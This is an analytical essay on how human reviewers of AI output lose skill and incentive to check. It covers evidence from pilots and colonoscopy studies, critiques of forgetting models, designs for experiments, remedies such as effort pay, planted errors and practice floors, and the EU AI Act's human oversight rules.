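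Firms may already be moving this way. Catrinescu cites American payroll data showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The cause is uncertain, since the European Central Bank attributes the weak market for young workers in the euro area mainly to the economic cycle. The figures also do not show a shortage of experts yet. Any shortage would appear when the people firms are not hiring now would have become senior.

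## What has been measured about losing and regaining skill

Every model so far assumes that people lose skill when AI does their work. The models with a point of no return also require the loss to sustain itself after its original cause is gone. Researchers have measured skill loss from AI use in several professions, though hardly ever in people who review AI output. They have barely tested whether the loss sustains itself.

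Practice does seem to fall. The open-source reviewers described at the start wrote fewer comments over time, and Park and colleagues cite a study in which programmers accepted 30% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions at first and 34% six months later. Krakauer cites experiments in which people who handed one task to a tool became more likely to hand over the next. But organizations rarely record how much unaided work people still do. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Gan and Gan report that three years later, government auditors found the agency poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

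### How fast unused skills fade

Much of the evidence on forgetting comes from people who stopped using a skill. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 such studies in *Factors that influence skill decay and retention*. People had lost almost nothing right after training, but after a year without practice their performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, which puts the average person below about 92% of people who have just finished training. Cognitive skills that depend on accuracy, such as a reviewer's, faded faster than physical skills that depend on speed.

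Krakauer fitted a curve to this trend and found half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. The curve assumes that the loss levels off, so in 48 days people lose half of the cognitive skill they will ever lose, not half of all they had. In the worked model, Ines takes about seven months to lose half of what she will ever lose. If she took 48 days, her employer would have about ten weeks to win her back with a stake of 100, instead of nearly ten months.

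That may be too pessimistic for an experienced reviewer, because the studies start from the end of training, and someone who has done a job for twenty years may forget more slowly. The results are also in standard deviations, which don't convert into a share of errors caught. And we can't use them to determine whether skill has a floor like Ines's 0.2, because the curve has a floor built in.

Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they have long experience and work with a machine that does most of the routine work. Casner and colleagues tested pilots in a simulator for *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014). The pilots had kept their ability to control the plane by hand better than their ability to do the thinking that manual flight requires, and a reviewer's work is nearly all thinking.

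Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Long experience is therefore weak protection against losing the skill, but a pilot who goes back to flying by hand may improve, however long ago they trained. The study compared different pilots rather than following the same ones over time, so it didn't observe anyone improving. Pilots who fly well by hand may also choose to do it more often.

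### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known measurement of unaided skill after AI use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021. Afterwards, the tool was on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

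In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

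The drop may not mean that the doctors lost skill. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, and the clinics became much busier. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI but leaving out the first 100 at each clinic after the tool arrived. Doctors in a hurry may find less. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

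Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The mix of reasons for the examination differed too. According to Bauer, the original analysis omitted this variable and a published correction restored it. The adjustment is still incomplete because the reason was unknown for 37% of patients.

The speed of the drop also makes forgetting a doubtful explanation. A doctor with decades of experience would have had to lose about a fifth of his ability within three months, even though the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period.

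A change in how the doctors looked for polyps seems at least as likely. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest that doctors start looking for the AI's marks instead of for polyps, a habit that could carry over to days when there are no marks. They cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes traveled less far across the screen when AI was on. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors moved their attention to other parts of the examination. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said they may simply have been putting in less effort. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

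The study can't show whether the doctors' effort or their skill fell, because it never tested them when they had a special reason to try. A stronger reason to look carefully might restore their detection rate at once if they were making less effort, but not if they had lost skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) concerns the same problem, since people who give up sooner once the AI is gone will do worse even if they have lost no skill.

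### Does the loss last?

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing whether a loss lasts. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

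| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was taken away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did clearly worse at the end than at the beginning. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than before, five more often, and two about as often. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding figure in the Polish study was 0.69, which is below that interval. A lasting loss of that size therefore looks unlikely among the Norwegian doctors, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

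The doctors may never have lost any skill, or they may have lost some while using AI and regained it afterward. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop could fade once the AI is gone. They didn't test anyone without AI during the middle phase, so they can't say whether their own doctors lost any skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and may hardly have relied on it.

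The less experienced doctors are harder to judge. Their examinations in the last phase came, on average, about 17 months after those in the first. They might have improved over that time without any AI, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection did not decline in the three years after AI arrived, but doctors could likewise have improved for other reasons in that time.

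The models with two stable outcomes also predict that anyone with some skill left improves once the AI is gone, so even a clear recovery in Norway would not have counted against them. A doctor without AI has to search for polyps himself, so he gets practice. Ines still has the AI when her employer restores her stake, and she can keep approving files without opening them.

### How fast people relearn

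People often keep more of a skill than they can show. Psychologists who study disuse distinguish *storage strength*, how well a person has learned something, from *retrieval strength*, how easily they can recall it now. Krakauer uses this distinction to separate skill that is lost from skill that is only hard to retrieve. Someone whose retrieval strength has faded can look incompetent on the first day back but recover quickly.

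In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and timed how much faster he learned them the second time. In 1984 Harry Bahrick published a study of how much people remembered of the Spanish they had learned in school up to fifty years earlier. Park and colleagues cite both studies as grounds for assuming that individuals keep a large capacity to relearn.

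Vocabulary and syllables are a long way from code review, and none of the studies of pilots or doctors described here timed how long a lapsed professional took to recover. (Regulators seem to expect it to be quick, since a lapsed reactor operator in the United States can return to duty after 40 hours of supervised work.)

Fast relearning would weaken the case that the loss of skill is irreversible, but it wouldn't remove the trap in the worked model, because Ines has to open the files before she can relearn anything. It would make the trap much easier to escape, though. If she relearned five times as fast as the model assumes, she would need two weeks of steady reading instead of ten, and an employer could easily pay for a very high stake for two weeks or insist that she do the reading.

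### Learning less is not the same as forgetting

Some experiments that people cite as evidence of lost skill measured how well people learned new material. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), gave students GPT-4 during practice sessions and then an exam without it. Students with unrestricted access scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI. In *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment with programmers learning a new software library. They found that AI help can affect how much people learn, depending on how people use it.

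These results are about newcomers, and failing to learn a skill is different from losing one. The difference matters for reviewers because those who trained with AI have no old skill to recover. Gan and Gan point out that Shen and Tamkin's experiment doesn't estimate how a checking skill declines over the long run.

Park and colleagues nevertheless use the students' exam results to estimate a rate of forgetting. They do the same in three other fields, with one published figure for each. If people have lost a given share of their skill after some length of exposure, the rate is

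−ln(1 − share lost) / length of exposure

The last column below shows how long it would take to lose half of one's skill at each rate.

| Field | Published figure | Counted as a loss of | Exposure | Rate | Half of skill lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | Scores 17% below those of students without AI | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
| Colonoscopy | Detection down from 28.4% to 22.4% | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 35 weeks |
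| Navigation | Correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory | 30% | 3 years | 0.010 per month | 6 years |
| Flying | 38% of pilots failed tests of situational awareness | 38% | 20 years | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

With one figure and one unknown rate, the formula is bound to fit, as would a straight line or any other curve with one adjustable number. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates have "zero degrees of freedom". Equations fitted this way would work in any field, though Park and colleagues see value in the fact that theirs work in four very different ones.

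Two of the four figures for skill loss don't measure how much skill people lost. The correlation for navigation measures how closely spatial memory tracked GPS use, and it would be the same if everyone's loss were half as large. The figure for flying, from another 2014 paper by Casner and Schooler, is the share of pilots who failed, which was 38%. A very small decline in skill could produce that failure rate if most pilots used to be just above the pass mark. Park and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that, if nearly all the pilots used to pass, average skill has fallen by about 38%.

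The comparison between fields has problems too. Park and colleagues say that the rates of forgetting differ by a factor of about 25, but they get this figure by dividing a rate per session by a rate per month. When both rates are in the same unit, forgetting is about 43 times as fast in colonoscopy as in flying. They attribute the slow rate in flying to physical skills lasting longer, but the tests that pilots failed measured situational awareness, which is a cognitive skill.

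None of the four estimates measures recovery, because Park and colleagues set the learning rate to 1 and estimated only forgetting. They cite the exam experiment as preliminary evidence of recovery, because students who had a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers did as well as those without AI. But Park and colleagues also report that those students showed no decline, so they had no loss to recover from.

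### What a fit to school scores can show

Their other test uses far more data, which comes from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The average mathematics score fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted their equation for skill to 102 scores from 15 countries, using the share of each country's people who were online to stand in for the share of work that people hand over. The fitted equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores.

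This tests only half of the model, because the internet figures replace the half that describes how people decide what to delegate. The second stable outcome depends on that decision, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence for or against a point of no return.

PISA also tests a new group of 15-year-olds each time, so a falling average means that later groups had learned less by that age, not that individuals lost skills they once had. Park and colleagues accept that the pandemic, curriculum changes and population shifts may also have affected scores, and that their analysis doesn't establish a cause.

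The fit is less impressive than it looks. They compare models by *BIC*, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each adjustable number, so lower is better. Their model scores 521 with three adjustable numbers, while a simple exponential decline scores 547 with 16, of which 15 are the countries' starting levels. But three numbers shared by all countries can't account for Indonesia starting far below Finland, so their model must also take each country's starting level from the data. If those 15 numbers are penalized as they are in the exponential model, its BIC rises to about 590, which is worse than the exponential's.

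The fitted rates also have odd consequences. They are 0.013 for learning and 0.004 for forgetting, apparently per year, judging by the size of the decline. At those rates, mathematical skill would eventually fall almost to zero in any country where more than about 76% of people stay online, though forgetting is so slow that this would take centuries. A population that delegated all its mathematics for ten years would lose about 4% of its skill, which doesn't fit well with the paper's warning that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo.

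A fit like this can show that a decline is consistent with a formula and roughly how fast the decline happened. Internet use rose throughout the period, so the scores can't show what would happen if reliance on technology fell again.

### A test for hysteresis

To test whether performance retraces its path, an experimenter has to raise people's reliance on AI, lower it again, and restore their original incentive. Krakauer proposes part of this test, which is to make a tool increasingly available to the same people until their competence collapses, then reduce its availability to see whether competence returns only when availability is much lower than it was at the collapse, as the model predicts.

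Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and regularly testing how well they find errors without it. Comparing teams that have the tool with teams still waiting for it would separate the tool's effect from the kind of trends that confound the colonoscopy study. But no team gives up the tool after getting it, so the design could measure a loss of skill but not whether the skill returns.

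A test for reviewers could combine the two and add pay. Suppose 400 people review AI-written changes that contain planted errors, for a stake high enough that they check. An experimenter then picks 300 of them at random and cuts their stake until they stop checking. The cut lasts one month for 100 people, three months for another 100, and six months for the rest, and then the old stake returns. The other 100 reviewers keep the old stake throughout. Nobody is retrained, and the AI stays available, so people who stopped checking can still approve changes without reading them.

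The different lengths of time away matter because the models predict different results for them. With a half-life of 48 days and the worked model's other numbers, a reviewer would start checking again after one month away but not after three. People vary, so the share who resume checking would fall gradually as time away increases. If there is only one resting point, everyone would recover, but those away longer would take more time.

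The experimenter would also have to measure skill separately from effort, with a paid test on cases whose correct answers are known. The test has to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases is too coarse to detect the loss from one period to the next in their example, but would easily distinguish a reviewer who catches 90% of errors from one who catches 20%. Reviewing 200 cases is a good deal of practice, so each person should take the test once and then leave the experiment.

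The result could also be misleading if the restored stake doesn't make reviewers think harder. The bonus experiment described earlier showed that people can collect a bonus without doing so, so the stake should be a payment for each planted error they catch, with a deduction for each false alarm. After months of approving everything, reviewers may also have come to believe that the AI never makes mistakes, so the experimenter should tell everyone the actual error rate when the old stake returns.

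| What lapsed reviewers do when the old stake returns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They check again and catch as many errors as before | Only their effort had fallen |
| They check again, catch fewer at first and then improve | They lost skill and are recovering slowly |
| They don't check, although they do well on the paid test | They still have the skill, so something else is holding them back |
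| They don't check, and they do badly on the paid test | They may be stuck because of lost skill |

People in the last row might still recover if the experimenter waited long enough. To find out, he could pick half of them at random, raise their stake sharply for a few months, and then return it to its old level. Both halves would then have the same AI and the same stake, and differ only in their history. If the half whose stake was raised keeps checking, the other half still doesn't, and neither is moving toward the other, he has found two stable outcomes under the same conditions.

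## What works when a higher stake does not

Once Ines has gone so long without checking that no stake her employer can afford will get her to start again, the employer can pay her for checking instead of for what she finds, plant errors for her to find, or retrain her. The table compares the first two options with a higher stake in the worked model. The AI errs 2% of the time, and her stake is 40 unless the employer raises it.

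| | Keeps a fully skilled reviewer checking | Restarts a fully decayed one |
|---|---|---|
| A higher stake | 50 | 250 |
| Pay for each case checked | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Planted errors | 0.5% of changes | 10.5% of changes |

### Paying for effort

Paying Ines for the effort of checking removes most of the gap between the two thresholds. A check costs her 1. At a stake of 40, it brings her 0.8 if she is fully skilled and 0.16 if her skill has fully decayed, so the employer can keep her checking with 0.2 per case or bring her back with 0.84, about four times as much. To bring her back with a higher stake instead, the employer has to raise it by 210, which is 21 times the increase that would have kept her. Effort pay also never has to exceed 1, the full cost of a check, even for a newcomer who would catch nothing and would not check at any stake.

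Effort pay doesn't save the employer money at first. An extra bounty of 210 on each of the 4 errors she would catch in 1,000 changes comes to 840, the same as the effort pay. But effort pay keeps him within any cap on pay per error, and he can lower it as she recovers. If she checks 1,000 changes a month, the extra pay that makes up for her lost skill comes to about 3,200 units over the whole recovery, or a little over three months of her working time. After that he still pays 0.2 per case for as long as the stake stays at 40.

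All this assumes he can tell whether she is really checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs that a reviewer has stopped. She may spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, take no longer over complicated work than simple work, or stop asking for more information when more is at risk. They warn that tracking such signs is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people know they are judged by it. People can also fake effort, as some did in Holstein and colleagues' picture experiment.

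Suppose Ines can pretend to check by scrolling through a file, which takes an effort of 0.1, and the employer catches her half the time and withholds her pay. A fully skilled reviewer would still check honestly for 0.2, but one whose skill has fully decayed would need 1.48, because her real checks find so little that she is more tempted to pretend. Poor monitoring therefore reopens much of the gap that paying for effort was meant to close.

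Mitchell and colleagues also propose having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This leaves evidence of effort and gives them better practice than reading does. But if it takes three times the effort, a fully decayed reviewer needs 2.84 per case, so an employer would probably ask for it only on a sample.

### Planting errors

The employer can also give Ines more errors to find. At a stake of 40, a reviewer whose skill has fully decayed starts checking when 12.5% of changes are wrong. Only 2% of the AI's changes are wrong, so he has to plant errors in another 105 of every 1,000. He can cut this to 30 after about ten weeks and eventually to 5. He has to tell her the rate, because she isn't opening the files and won't notice the added errors. A planted error also has to matter as much to her as a real one. If she checks mainly out of conscience, she may not care about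 an error that could never have harmed anyone, unless she gets a bounty for finding it.

Yin and colleagues base a payment scheme on planted errors. For each task, the employer makes the AI's output wrong on purpose with probability ρ and otherwise leaves it alone. He pays a bonus b whenever the reviewer corrects a planted error. She knows ρ and b, but not which tasks contain planted errors. In their simplest example, effort e catches an error with probability e and costs e²/2, and she chooses

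e = ρ × b

If he plants errors in 5% of tasks and offers a bonus of 16, her effort is 0.8 and the bonuses average 0.64 per task. These figures don't depend on the AI's own error rate, whether it is 5% or 0.01%. Ordinary spot checks don't work this way, because a randomly chosen output is usually correct, so a reviewer who reads nothing gets credit for it.

Yin and colleagues hold skill constant. If skill varies instead, and a reviewer with skill s and effort e catches an error with probability s × e, her effort becomes ρ × b × s. A reviewer whose skill has fully decayed then needs five times the bonus to try as hard as a fully skilled one. Planted errors keep a reviewer's incentive from weakening as the AI improves, but they don't make up for lost skill.

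Planted errors can help a reviewer regain lost skill. If her employer tells her afterward which ones she missed, she gets feedback on all 105, whereas she may never hear about the real errors she misses. But she may become good at finding only the kinds of error her employer plants.

Making realistic errors takes work. The employer can easily alter correct outputs in bulk, but the results may not look like the AI's own mistakes. He can also reuse real AI mistakes that someone has corrected. These are harder to recognize as tests, but a department that has stopped checking has few of them. At 20 real errors a month, collecting 105 would take more than five months even if someone caught every one. Before anyone uses the work, he must also remove every planted error that Ines misses, which at first means 84 of the 105.

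The published tests of the scheme used real survey and protein data but simulated workers, whose effort followed the formula, so they don't show how people respond to planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed planted errors as a signal that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. A break would help a reviewer who is tired, but not one who has too little at stake.

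### Training and what has to follow it

Training can rebuild Ines's skill before she has any reason of her own to check. The table shows how long she would need to train to get from a skill of 0.2 to the level at which a given stake will keep her checking, if training builds skill as fast as checking does in the model.

| Stake after training | Skill she needs | Months of training |
|---|---|---|
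| 40 | No skill is enough | Not applicable |
| 51 | 0.98 | 18.5 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| 150 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

An employer who offers a higher stake can therefore provide less training. But if he plans on a stake of 60 and ends the training after four months, the reviewer's skill is only 0.64 and she goes back to approving without reading.

If he trains her for the full 7.8 months and then returns the stake to 40, she could catch about 17 of 20 errors but catches none, because she stops checking on the first day. Within seven months she has lost half the skill she gained. So he needs to provide both training and enough incentive for her to keep checking.

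The training can use simulations instead of live work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review that found medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They add that counting course hours doesn't show whether people learned, so the employer also has to test them on new cases.

### When the support can stop

At a stake of 60, Ines's skill can settle at either 0.2 or 1. The employer has to raise it above 0.83 only once, by any means, because after that each check is worth the effort to her and keeps her in practice. At a stake of 40, she needs permanent support, because her skill can settle only at 0.2 and falls again whenever the support ends. Once she has recovered, the support can be small, such as 0.2 per case or 5 planted errors in 1,000 changes.

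An employer can test whether temporary support is enough by giving a reviewer who is in full practice the same work at the same stake as Ines. If that reviewer is still checking carefully a year later and Ines isn't, there are probably two stable outcomes, and a temporary push should work. If her checking declines too, the stake is probably too low to keep anyone checking carefully. A few months wouldn't be long enough for the test, since in one version of the model a reviewer kept checking for five months before she stopped.

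Huang and Vishnoi propose estimating the basin boundary from work records. The employer records how much each person delegates, has people do some randomly chosen tasks without AI, and scores the AI alone on similar tasks. The employer then uses changes over time to estimate how fast people forget and change their habits, and calculates the boundary. The fitted equations always contain two outcomes, so a good fit wouldn't prove that two exist in practice. A better test is whether people who start on opposite sides of the estimated boundary move toward different outcomes.

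He also needs to know whether a reviewer lacks skill or just defers to the machine. Gan and Gan suggest testing people with and without an automated checker that flags suspect work. They score each test with a standard measure of detection,

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct work rejected)

where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Staff who catch 50% of errors unaided and wrongly reject 5% of good work have a d′ of 1.645, or 2.7 when squared. In Gan and Gan's model, the squared scores of independent sources add up. If the checker alone scores 6.25, staff using it should score about 9, which means catching 91% of errors.

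If they catch only 80%, their squared score is about 6.2, so they lose more than 40% of what the checker could add. They may be deferring to the checker, or the checker may rely on the same evidence they do. A low score without the checker points to a lack of skill instead, provided people had good reason to try.

### Practice floors

An employer can also keep Ines from losing so much skill by setting a *practice floor*, a required minimum of work done without AI.

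Gan and Gan report that two American industries require recent practice. A licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, roughly a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must do 40 hours of the work under supervision before resuming. All operators also take an annual operating test and practice specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

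Counting how much people practice doesn't ensure that they practice the right skills. A pilot can make three takeoffs and landings and still leave most of the flying to the autopilot. The government auditors mentioned earlier also found that the Federal Aviation Administration had no process to ensure that pilots who rely on automation stay proficient at flying by hand. Similarly, a reviewer could fill a quota of hours by approving files without reading them.

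Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for reviewers, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that reviewers must be able to catch, rather than on hours.

Park and colleagues simulated a practice floor in a population whose AI is 90% as capable as a human expert. The table compares their results with the effect of the same floor on Ines, assuming her employer makes her check that share of cases properly and she skips the rest.

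| Required practice | Average skill in Park and colleagues' simulation | Where Ines's skill settles | Stake that would make her check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.20 | 250 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.35 | 145 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 107 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.57 | 88 |
| 40% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 76 |

With a 20% floor, people end up with less than a third of full skill. Park and colleagues emphasize that this is 92% more than with no floor, but people with no floor lose most of their skill. Only the 40% floor leaves people with skill above 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience.

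They estimate that a day without AI reduces that day's output by about 20%. Working without it one day in five therefore reduces the week's output by 4%. If AI doubles what a person gets done, a day without it halves that day's output and reduces the week's by 10%.

A 20% floor would more than halve the stake needed to bring Ines back to full checking, but in the meantime she would check only 200 of 1,000 changes and catch about 2 of the 20 errors. An employer who wants the errors caught has to get her to check the other 800.

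The right size for a floor depends heavily on how people learn. Bauer's minimum engagement share for radiology was 92%. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone who does 20% of her tasks herself and delegates the rest settles at a skill of only 0.11. The equations require a floor of about two thirds to rule out dependence entirely when the AI's skill is 0.5, and 97% when it is 0.95.

Huang and Vishnoi look at other ways to shift the boundary between skill and dependence, though not at a floor of this kind. In one, people cut back on AI twice as fast when it does worse than they do. For people more skilled than the AI, this raises the boundary as much as doubling the reward for good work would. It has no effect for people less skilled than the AI, because on average the AI doesn't do worse than they do. This change would therefore help few people if the AI were very accurate.

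The cost on delegation described earlier also helps the less skilled, as does a penalty for AI-written work that a teacher detects. If the teacher detects half of it, learners respond to an AI with a skill of 0.95 as though its skill were 0.84. Such a penalty may suit a school, but a reviewer is supposed to work with AI output. An employer would instead have to penalize approving it unread, perhaps by deducting pay when a reviewer misses planted errors.

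### Enough skill to last until training helps

Training that starts after a problem appears comes too late for the first decisions. Gan and Gan calculate how much capability an organization must already have when its automated checker fails. If a share q of capability survives each period, and new training takes L periods to help, then

starting capability = required capability / q^(L − 1)

For a required capability of 1, a 10% loss per period and a delay of four periods, this gives the starting capability of 1.372 mentioned earlier. With a delay of eight periods, it would be about 2.1. By the same arithmetic, a department that needs ten skilled reviewers and loses 10% of them each period would have to start with 14 if the delay were four periods.

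The organization needs less if people already in training will be ready sooner, or if checking by hand during the breakdown keeps staff in practice. It can also make up for missing skill by rejecting more work. In Gan and Gan's example with the strongest checker, staff catch 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. If they accept false alarms on 20% of good work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6%. This creates four times as many false alarms for someone to deal with, so it suits a short breakdown better than a long one. The organization might also postpone decisions or suspend the service.

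### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight mainly in Articles 14 and 26, neither of which applies yet. A 2026 amendment delayed the part of the Act that contains both, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. According to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

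Article 14 concerns how companies design high-risk systems. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarizes it, the people overseeing a system should be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. For some biometric identification systems, the European Commission's *Article 14* also generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

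Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The article leaves them free to organize their own resources.

Gan and Gan point out that neither article says how people should keep their competence when the AI does the routine work. Suppose Ruth's employer had to comply with Article 26. She was competent and trained when she got the job, and she still has the authority to reject a change. She would now catch only 2 errors in 20, so she arguably no longer has the "necessary competence". But her employer would find this out only by testing her, which the article doesn't mention.

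The articles also do little about incentives. A reviewer who knows about automation bias still gains nothing from opening a file that is almost certainly correct. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review that found training and instructions had not prevented automation bias, even among experts. A second reviewer can weaken the incentive to check. If Ines cares only that someone catches the errors, and she expects a colleague to catch half of them, a stake of 40 is worth 20 to her.

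Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticize the Act for dividing responsibility for automation bias unevenly between AI providers and the organizations that use their systems. They also expect the duty to make people aware of this bias to be hard to enforce. The 2026 amendment also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organizations now have to take measures that support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

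The technical standards could fill some of these gaps. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one harmonized standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The remaining standards could include regular unaided tests with planted errors, which would show whether overseers can still catch mistakes.
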